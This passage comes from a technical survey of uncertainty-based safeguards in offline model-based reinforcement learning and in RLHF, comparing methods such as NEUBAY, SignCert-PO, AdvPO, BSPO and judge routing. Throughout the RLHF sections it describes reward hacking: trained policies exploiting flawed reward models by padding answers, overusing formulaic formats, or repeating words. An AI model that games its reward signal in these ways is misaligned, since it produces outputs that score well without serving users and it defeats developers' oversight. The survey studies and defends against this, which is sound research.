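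RAVL puts the gate on the values instead. It trains $N$ value networks and uses the lowest estimate in the target:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i} Q^i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The networks are not trained at edge-of-reach states, so they disagree there and the minimum is low. EDAC, the ensemble method that did well in the offline benchmarks, takes the same minimum but learns only from recorded actions, so it penalises any action that differs much from them. RAVL also learns from the policy's own imagined actions, so its penalty falls mainly on the edge-of-reach states. RAVL scored 78.7 on HalfCheetah's medium dataset, compared with 65.9 for EDAC, but EDAC scored higher on Hopper's.

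A penalty that uses the value function can still miss errors in it. MOBILE samples possible next states from the model, computes a value target for each, and penalises the spread of those targets. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the sampling adds a lot of noise. They calculate the spread directly, by passing a mean and a variance through the layers of the value network, and training converged faster with similar final performance. But both methods start from the model's uncertainty about the next state, so if the model predicts a single next state with certainty, the spread is zero however wrong the value estimate for that state is.

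Model errors can still do harm. Sims and colleagues note that value errors dominate on the main benchmarks because learned models are very accurate there, and that other tasks may need both safeguards. The gap between 3,656 and 2,810 on Hopper is also hard to attribute to a value network, because it compares returns in the model with returns in the simulator.

### NEUBAY and the untried arm

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, deal with inflated values by making rollouts much longer. With a rollout of $H$ steps, the value target is

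$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}\;+\;\gamma^H Q(\text{final state}).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 100 in the value estimate at the end of a rollout adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 and 0.6 after 512. Long rollouts replace most of the value estimate with predicted rewards, which are less biased if the model is good.

Their method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), also drops the penalty. Conservative methods in effect choose the policy with the best result under the worst model $m$ that fits the data. NEUBAY maximises the average over plausible models:

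$$\max_\pi \min_{m} J(\pi,m)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim P(m\mid\text{data})}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. An ensemble of 100 models, all with equal weight, stands in for the distribution. Each rollout uses one of these models throughout, and the policy has a memory of what has happened so far. It can therefore learn to work out from experience which kind of world it is in and adapt.

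A two-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses between two slot machines for 100 pulls, shows the benefit. Arm 0 pays half the time. The records contain only pulls of arm 0, and the ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about arm 1. A large enough penalty on uncertainty makes the agent pull arm 0 every time, even if arm 1 always pays. The agent never gets the evidence that would reduce its uncertainty, so the penalty remains. The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 briefly and then settles on whichever arm is better.

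Suppose the Bayesian agent needs 10 pulls to find out which arm is better. If arm 1 wins 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent wins about 90 times and the penalised agent 50. If arm 1 wins 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent wins 46 times and the penalised agent still wins 50. In the experiment, the Bayesian agent likewise won slightly less than the penalised agent when arm 1 was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

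This partly solves the problem of a good treatment that few patients have received, but only if some bad choices are tolerable and the agent sees the results quickly. Trying an unknown drug on 10 patients could harm them, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

### Where NEUBAY cuts its rollouts

NEUBAY still ends a rollout when the model's predictions become too uncertain. It measures the uncertainty of a state-action pair as the standard deviation across the 100 models' average predictions. It calculates this for every recorded pair and sets the cutoff at quantile $\zeta$ of the results. At $\zeta=1$, a rollout continues until it reaches a pair more uncertain than any in the data, the same level that worked best for MOReL on Hopper.

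If imagined pairs were independent draws from the data, rollouts would last 10 steps on average at $\zeta=0.9$ and 1,000 at $\zeta=0.999$. In practice, at $\zeta=1$, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. Rollouts this long also depend on normalising the network's internal features at each step. Without this normalisation, the predicted states diverged after about 10 steps in one test.

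On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the average score fell as the gate became stricter, from 80.1 at $\zeta=1$ to 69.6 at 0.999, 45.1 at 0.99 and 22.5 at 0.9. The stricter gate shortened rollouts and made training depend more on value estimates, which became severely inflated. Under MOReL, by contrast, a stricter gate lowered the estimated return because the policy earned nothing more after a halt. The effect of a cutoff therefore depends on what return the method assumes after it.

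Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The table compares its average scores with those of the best conservative method on D4RL and NeoRL locomotion, and with those of the best model-based method on the other datasets.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
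| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY did not have the best average on any of the four benchmarks, but it set new records on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with medium quality and narrow coverage, where conservative methods were usually better. This fits the bandit example, since an agent gains most from trying new things when the recorded behaviour is poor. The ensemble may also represent the plausible worlds badly when the data is narrow.

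Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gave mixed results. It raised the score on Hopper's medium dataset from 54.2 to 105.8 and also helped on a pen-handling task with human demonstrations. On the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, every penalty tested lowered the average from 43.2 to 12.0 or less. Across the D4RL locomotion datasets, small penalties made almost no difference and the largest lowered the average to 57.4.

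The best penalty differed between datasets, and finding it required scores from the true environment. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings this way, including for the rival methods, as is usual in the field. A developer with only the records couldn't tune them this way.

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, keep the Bayesian set of models but make the pessimism adjustable. At each step, their method averages the $k$ lowest values $q_i$ predicted by the models, with weights proportional to $\exp(-q_i/\lambda)$. If three models predict 3, 8 and 10, with $k=2$ and $\lambda=5$, the result is about 4.3, between the worst case of 3 and the three-model average of 7. If the models agree, the result equals their common prediction, so the pessimism applies only where they differ. Lin, Wang and Zheng report state-of-the-art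 results with fixed settings, which would be more practical than tuning them for each dataset.

### Cutoffs in model training and deployment

A cutoff can also help while the world model itself is learning. Training a model on its own multi-step predictions wastes computation early on, when the later steps are mostly wrong. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) ends these training rollouts once the predictions of five heads differ too much. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, this matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72% fewer rollout steps. Fixed 8-step training used 66% fewer steps, but its error was larger when predicting 160 steps ahead (0.458 against 0.389).

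Zymla and colleagues then recorded the rollout lengths the gate had chosen and replayed them in a new run without the gate. The accuracy was the same, so the benefit came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them. The uncertainty estimate was useful for finding that schedule without trial and error.

They trained policies in the resulting model using the approach of *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots, and saw no clear improvement in the policies. Larger penalties narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated returns but also lowered the imagined reward.

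*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) applies MOReL's disagreement threshold after training, when a finished policy plans ahead in its world model before each action. The planner assumes slightly unfavourable outcomes to prepare for conditions that differ from training, which pushes its rollouts into less familiar states. On a simulated robot arm with altered joints, planning with the threshold made the policy more robust, but planning without it did worse than the original policy with no planning.

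## Targeted penalties in training language models on a learned reward

During training, a language model can try any response and immediately get a proxy score for it, so unlike an offline system, it never runs short of scores. But nobody checks whether the scores are right. Targeted penalties either lower the scores that look doubtful or shrink the updates that depend on them.

### Combining an ensemble's scores

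Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from an ensemble into one reward:

$$\bar r,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The mean gives little protection, because one reward model that greatly overrates a response can pull the average up. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, and it needs no tuning. The third rule penalizes disagreement between the models, with weight $\lambda$.

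*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from the worst-case formula behind its graded gate by setting $\kappa$ to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The effective reward then tends to the ensemble's mean as $\beta$ grows and to the ensemble's minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective reward is $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the third rule with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

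Suppose one response has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\beta=0.5$ their effective rewards are 1.0 and 1.56, so the second response ranks higher. At $\beta=5$ they are 1.90 and about 1.60, so the first ranks higher. The order changes at $\beta=1.2$.

Using the same $\beta$ for both purposes makes some sense, because a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference, which is when a wrong score does the most damage. If the reference policy is evenly split between these two responses, the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ picks the second one 75% of the time with the uncertainty penalty and 31% of the time without it. At $\beta=5$ the policy stays close to an even split either way.

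The normal approximation can be very inaccurate at small $\beta$. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and the other two score it at 0. The mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44. At $\beta=0.2$ the exact formula gives 0.32, while the approximation gives −1.2, which is lower than any member's score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. *A Unifying Lens* still recommends the approximation for small ensembles, because they estimate the finer details of the distribution even less accurately. The paper's choice of $\lambda$ also depends on the variance being the right size, so a developer with a miscalibrated ensemble may do better by tuning $\lambda$ separately.

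### Successes and shared errors

To test the rules, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, known as a gold reward model, in place of the true reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. In some runs, they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. The gold model then scored the policies optimized against the smaller models.

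In one test, the system sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules produced a higher final gold reward than a single reward model did, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the gold reward, while the two cautious rules did not.

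In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold reward but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty 20 times as large ($\beta=0.2$), and the policy then performed significantly worse. This is good evidence that a targeted penalty can reduce how much uniform caution a developer needs.

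*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to combine the KL penalty with an uncertainty penalty. In practice, the KL penalty on a sampled response is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the policy produces a poor answer 0.1% of the time and the reference policy produces it 0.2% of the time, the logarithm is −0.69, so the answer gets a small bonus and the KL penalty does nothing to offset an inflated proxy score. Zhai and colleagues add a second penalty, proportional to the standard deviation of the reward across an ensemble of low-rank adapters. Because adapters trained on the same model tend to agree too much, they also train the adapters to differ from one another.

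The main weakness of the whole approach is agreement between reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, fine-tuning five pretrained models five times each. On familiar data, the reward models' accuracies differed by less than about one percentage point. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and ensembles of them gave less protection. Coste and colleagues used this weaker kind of ensemble.

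Even in the more varied ensembles, members shared errors. Policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for overall quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. The variance penalty barely lowers the reward for these shared errors. At $\beta=0.5$, a padded answer that every member overrates, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, still has an effective reward of 2.495.

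*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors average out, and the trained policy converges to the best one for their average reward. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to the best one for a biased reward. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum reward across members worked worse than the other rules they tried, including the median and the mean minus one standard deviation.

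### Doubtful signs

An uncertain score does not always matter. If a reward model gives a good response a score of 5 when it deserves 4, the policy still learns to produce more such responses, only a little too quickly. The error matters much more if it puts a bad response's score above the average. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base a method called SignCert-PO on this difference.

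The method builds on Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that samples $K$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the group's average:

$$A_j=r_j-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k.$$

This is the response's advantage. Training makes the response more likely if $A_j$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The subtraction also removes any offset in the scores.

SignCert-PO asks how much the reward model would have to change for the sign to flip. It treats the score as a weighted sum of features $h_j$, as a Bayesian last layer does. If the weights change by $\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average features. The most damaging change of length $\epsilon$ therefore moves the advantage by $\epsilon\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert$, and the sign survives any change shorter than

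$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

This radius is small if the response is nearly average in score, or if its features are unusual for the group. SignCert-PO then multiplies each advantage by

$$\rho_j=1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}.$$

Suppose two responses have advantages of 0.5 and 0.1, both have a feature deviation of 2, and $\epsilon=0.1$. Their radii are 0.25 and 0.05, so their weights are 0.6 and −1. These weights shrink the first advantage to 0.3 and change the second to −0.1, so training makes the second response less likely even though the reward model scored it above average.

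The method sets $\epsilon$ to a quantile of the radii in each batch instead of fixing it. At the 0.4 quantile, the 40% of responses with radii below $\epsilon$ are flagged and get negative weights. The other responses' weights are also reduced, to 0.5 when the radius is twice $\epsilon$ and to 0.9 when it is ten times $\epsilon$.

Reversing the flagged updates has a surprisingly strong effect. With the deviation and $\epsilon$ from the example, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.19, and an advantage of −0.01 becomes 0.19. Two responses with almost identical scores can therefore get large updates in opposite directions, each against the reward model's ranking. Setting negative weights to zero would ignore such responses, but Ono and colleagues choose not to do this.

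The radius accounts only for changes to the final weights, though errors can arise anywhere in the network. Ono and colleagues tested this simplification by adding random noise to the whole reward model. A response's radius had a correlation of 0.72 with how often its sign survived. The sign also matched the gold model's more often for responses with larger radii. Pan and colleagues also reweight advantages, but they use their calibrated estimate of reward uncertainty instead of a radius. They report less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO.

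### One worst case or many

SignCert-PO imagines a separate adversary for every response. A more traditional approach looks for the single set of weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. If the weights can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst average reward is

$$\mathbb E[r]-\epsilon\,\big\lVert\mathbb E[h]\big\rVert,$$

where both averages run over the policy's responses. Ono and colleagues prove that the penalty then acts on all responses along one shared direction, that of the average features. It takes no account of which scores are reliable.

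Suppose the average features are $(4,0)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. The shared adversary lowers the first weight by 0.1, which reduces an average response's reward by 0.4. A response with features $(5,0)$ loses 0.5, while one with features $(4,3)$ loses the same 0.4 as an average response, even though it is the more unusual of the two. With separate adversaries, the deductions from the size of the two advantages would be 0.1 and 0.3. Applying a shared adversary to the sum of the advantages wouldn't help either, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

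Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, nevertheless argue for a shared worst case. Their method, AdvPO, treats the reward model's final weights as unreliable in the directions that the preference data cover poorly. It records this coverage in a matrix $M$, much as a Bayesian last layer does. It also compares the policy with a set of reference responses, such as good answers from people. If $g$ is the difference between the average features of the two sets, the penalty is

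$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g},$$

where $b$ sets the size of the plausible error. An average shift in a poorly covered direction therefore costs more.

AdvPO's penalty is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response because individual differences can cancel. Suppose half the policy's responses are one unit more accurate than the reference responses and half are one unit less. A penalty on each response would apply to all of them, but AdvPO applies none because the average has not changed. Because it uses the average, AdvPO also can't single out the responses whose scores are wrong.

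Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with a method that applied the same kind of uncertainty estimate to each response separately. A combination of GPT-4 and human judges preferred AdvPO's responses 36% to 24.5% on a dialogue task and 67% to 30% on summaries, with ties making up the rest. Some of this advantage came from the reference responses, since AdvPO without them lost to the full version 74% to 17% on summaries. The result is also weak evidence against SignCert-PO, because SignCert-PO measures each response against its own group and so does not penalise features that the whole group shares.

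### Unfamiliar tokens and sharp peaks

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which treats unfamiliar text as unreliable. Its reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on. If that output gives a token essentially no chance of coming next, BSPO counts the token as unsupported and assigns it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values. BSPO therefore applies a hard cutoff to individual tokens, similar to MOReL's halting state.

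The distinction between supported and unsupported responses does pick out unreliable scores. In the paper's experiments, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses and 58.1% of those between unsupported ones. Gold reward kept rising under BSPO with reward models of three sizes, while most of the other methods eventually lowered it. In theory, BSPO finds the policy that the reward model rates highest among those that use only supported tokens, so it cannot correct the reward model's errors about familiar text, such as a preference for padding. Another problem is that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported responses.

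Gradient regularisation, which Ackermann and colleagues used in the maths experiments with a weak judge, treats sharp peaks in the reward as unreliable. If a few extra brackets turn a poor answer into an excellent one, the score probably reflects a flaw in the judge. The method maximises

$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the policy's expected proxy reward, the gradient describes how $J$ changes as the policy's parameters change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the method moves the parameters slightly along the gradient and measures how the gradient changes. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, where generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

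When policies were trained on general instructions with a learned reward model, those trained with gradient regularisation beat the dataset's reference answers more often than those trained with a KL penalty. The largest policy, with 3 billion parameters, won 59.2% of these comparisons when trained with gradient regularisation and 52.8% when trained with the KL penalty. The gains at two smaller sizes were under two percentage points. Gradient regularisation does not flag particular inputs, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could steer training towards a broad region where the reward is wrong. A reward model that gives slightly more for every extra sentence might create such a region.

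### Win rates against a gold model

Ono and colleagues compared several of these methods on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions. They labelled the preference data with a gold model, trained a smaller reward model on it, and then used the gold model to compare the trained policy's responses with reference answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the policy won. Dr.GRPO has an ordinary KL penalty but no penalty for uncertainty.

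| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
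| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, BSPO won by 12 points and plain Dr.GRPO was slightly ahead of SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO was largest with the smallest model and only 1.3 points on summaries with the 3-billion-parameter model. In a further test with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, SignCert-PO scored 89.0% and Dr.GRPO 87.3%. Several of the competing methods' results come from single runs, and Ono and colleagues wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public code.

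The ensemble penalty did worse than no uncertainty penalty in all four summary settings. With Pythia 1B, it won 6.1% of comparisons, while Dr.GRPO won 21.0% and the model before reward training won 15.7%. The ensemble had three reward models with 410 million parameters each, but three with a billion parameters did no better, at 5.9%. One resulting summary, of a post about turning someone down, kept repeating the word "help". All three reward models may have overrated such text. Offsets may also have contributed, because this version of the penalty subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which offsets distort.

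This is hard to reconcile with Coste and colleagues' success, though their experiments used different data and models. Ensemble penalties can evidently make results worse, and a developer without a gold model might not notice.

### Tuning and the source of the gains

Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model on the evaluation prompts. A developer who has only a proxy reward can't choose settings this way, and the choice of settings matters a lot for SignCert-PO. The table shows results for Pythia 1B on summaries, with reward models trained on a small and a very large set of preference pairs. The last column shows how often the reward model agreed with the gold model on pairs of the policy's own responses, averaged over training.

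| Flagged share | Win rate, 116,000 pairs | Win rate, 2.3 million pairs | Reward-model accuracy, 2.3 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr.GRPO) | 21.0% | 64.1% | 59.8% |
| 10% | 20.3% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| 25% | 42.8% | 48.2% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 49.8% | 47.3% | 62.6% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 53.4% | 49.2% | 67.2% |

With the small dataset, flagging 40% of responses nearly tripled the win rate. With the large dataset, every flagged share lowered the win rate, and 40% lowered it most. The large-dataset results come from single runs with an overfitted reward model, so the actual harm may be smaller. But flagging 40% also lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's win rate by almost seven points with the small dataset, where the differences between runs were small.

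The last column suggests that these methods should not be judged by the reward model's accuracy alone. As the policy moved away from its starting point in the main Pythia 1B experiment, the reward model's accuracy fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO, which is no better than guessing, but stayed near 60% under SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues take this as the reason the method works, and it probably is part of the reason. With the large dataset, however, the share that kept the reward model most accurate gave the lowest win rate, so a policy can stay where the reward model is accurate and still fail to improve much.

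The 39-point gain on Pythia 1B also depends on when training stops. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point before collapsing to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. A developer who knew when to stop would therefore gain about six points from SignCert-PO. Avoiding the collapse is still valuable because developers can't identify the peak without a gold model. But Ackermann and colleagues got 62.2% from GRPO with a tuned KL penalty on the same task with the same base and gold models, and 78.1% when they periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. The two papers' training set-ups may differ in ways that matter, but SignCert-PO's largest gain was over a baseline that can evidently do much better.

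Most of that gain came from giving less weight to responses with small advantages. Ono and colleagues tried a version that weights responses only by the size of the advantage, ignoring how unusual their features are. It won 54.3% of comparisons, or 33 of the 39 points gained by the full method. This is surprising because the paper motivates the radius with a small example in which the hacked responses have the highest scores and unusual features. In the language-model experiments, however, feature deviation varied little between heavily and lightly weighted responses. The method therefore seems to work mainly by removing noisy updates, and may do less against a confident error that gives a response a very high score.

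Smaller updates also slow the policy's drift from the reference, which could explain part of the benefit. It doesn't explain all of it, because Ono and colleagues found that the reward model was more accurate under SignCert-PO than under Dr.GRPO even at the same KL divergence. The methods also ranked the same on Pythia 1B when a judge from a different model family replaced the gold model, with SignCert-PO winning 43.7% of comparisons and Dr.GRPO 13.3%.

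SignCert-PO still needed the uniform KL penalty. Ono and colleagues varied the KL coefficient on the same task, and SignCert-PO beat Dr.GRPO at $\beta=0.005$ and $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.001$ the gold reward collapsed under both methods, which supports keeping some uniform penalty alongside a targeted one.

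## Sending only uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

Routing replaces doubtful scores with better ones, whereas a penalty lowers a doubtful score whether or not it is wrong. A scorer that costs little to run handles most cases, and a gate sends the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Because each referral uses some of the budget, the gate should refer cases where a second opinion is likely to improve the decision.

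### Routing uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues use a reward model with 8 billion parameters that compares two responses at a time, and they measure its uncertainty with SNGP. If the uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, they send the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. Otherwise, they use the reward model's prediction.

The judge answers only that the first response is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. The method turns these verdicts into reward differences of 2, −2 and 0, so training can mix them with the reward model's predictions. With $K$ responses to a prompt, the advantage of response $i$ is its average difference from the others:

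$$A_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i} d_{ij}.$$

Suppose the reward model puts a response ahead of two others by 0.4 and 0.6, and the comparison with a third goes to the judge. The advantage is 1.0 if the judge prefers the response and −0.33 if it prefers the third. A single referral can therefore determine whether training makes a response more or less likely.

Any use of a better judge should raise accuracy, so as a control, Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results on RM-Bench, a test with 11,943 pairs in which style is often a misleading cue. The last two columns divide each improvement by the 20.1-point gap between the reward model and the judge.

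| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Share of available gain, uncertain | Share of available gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 3% | 2% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 18% | 10% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 43% | 27% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 69% | 45% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |

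Random routing captures a share of the gain roughly equal to the share of pairs it sends. Sending an uncertain pair adds about 1.6 or 1.7 times as much gain as sending a random one. Even so, a developer who can send only a tenth of the pairs still misses more than four-fifths of the available gain.

Targeting uncertain pairs worked better on RewardBench, where the reward model was already right 87.3% of the time and the judge 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 89.2%, which closed 38% of the gap between the two. Random routing closed 4% of the gap.

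The results varied by category. On ordinary chat, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of all pairs to the judge gave 98.3% accuracy, better than the reward model (95.8%) or the judge (95.5%) alone. On safety, with the same share sent, routing by uncertainty was less accurate than routing at random (90.0% versus 91.6%). The reward model probably made many of its safety errors on pairs with low uncertainty, which the gate never sent to the judge.

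Uncertain pairs also take the judge longer. When Xu and colleagues sent 24.1% of RewardBench pairs to the judge, the whole test took 540 seconds with uncertain pairs and 361 seconds with random ones. Routing by uncertainty was still more efficient, because sending only 9.2% of pairs took 245 seconds and gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the 361-second random run.

### Results after training

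To test whether better comparisons lead to a better policy, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 19,456 prompts, with four responses per prompt. They then evaluated it on three benchmarks where other language models grade the answers.

| Training signal | Pairs sent | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
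| Before reward training | none | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | none | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs to judge | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs to judge | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random pairs to judge | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

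Uncertainty routing beat random routing in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small. The largest gain over the reward model alone on Arena-Hard is 1.7 points, and the confidence intervals extend about two points either side. Two of the random runs did worse on Arena-Hard than no routing, which is hard to explain except as noise. The judge did not compare every pair in any run, so it is unclear how much improvement was available.

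The gains may have been modest partly because the training responses were fairly familiar to the reward model. The same uncertainty cutoff flagged 24.1% of pairs on RewardBench and 26.7% on RM-Bench, but only 6.6% during training. If the reward model was mostly right about those responses, the judge had less to correct. Xu and colleagues suggest using the judge's verdicts as new training data for the reward model, which might help more over a long run, but they did not try this.

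### When the judge's margin is a poor guide

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested routing on a different decision and got a more discouraging result. For each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored four responses from 0 to 100, and the system kept the one with the highest score. For a limited number of prompts, the system could instead use reference scores to keep the response that was actually best.

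The obvious rule, consulting the reference scores when the judge's top two scores are close, did only slightly better in a test than choosing prompts at random. The test used 500 of the prompts and consulted the reference scores for 25% of them. Random choice gave an average quality of 0.798 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the prompts with the smallest margins gave 0.800, and a perfect choice would have given 0.836. Choosing by margin therefore achieved about 5% of the possible improvement over random choice.

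Part of the problem is that the judge used only about 20 different scores. For 99% of the prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the margin between the top two scores was zero and gave no way to rank those prompts.

The second problem would remain even with finer scores. The expected gain from consulting the reference, given an observable signal $W$, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}\mid W]=P(\text{judge wrong}\mid W)\times\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid\text{judge wrong},W].$$

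Suppose the judge is wrong on 60% of small-margin prompts, where each error loses 0.10, and on 50% of large-margin prompts, where each error loses 0.12. The expected gain from correcting the judge is 0.06 per prompt in both groups, so the margin is useless for routing even though it predicts errors. Landesberg's data showed a similar cancellation. Larger margins went with slightly fewer errors (a correlation of 0.063) but often with larger losses when the judge was wrong, and the correlation between margin and gain was −0.033.

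Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score worked better. Interval width had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain, and routing by width gave an average quality of 0.808, or 26% of the improvement available over random routing. Wide intervals predicted both more errors and larger losses. The intervals were badly calibrated, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but they still ranked the prompts usefully. Scoring each response five times and measuring the spread gave the same correlation but took five times as many judge calls. On a set of maths problems, the correlation between interval width and gain fell to 0.13.

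### Why the two studies differ

The 18% from RM-Bench is not directly comparable with Landesberg's 5% and 26%, because it is a share of everything the stronger judge could add, while Landesberg's figures are shares of what perfect routing could add beyond random routing. A perfect router on RM-Bench would send only pairs that the reward model gets wrong and the judge gets right. These make up at least a fifth of the pairs, so sending 10.7% of all pairs would raise accuracy to about 78.7%. Random routing reached 70.0% and uncertainty routing with SNGP reached 71.6%, which is 1.6 of the 8.7 points between random and perfect routing. This share is also 18%, by coincidence, and it falls between Landesberg's results for margin and interval width.

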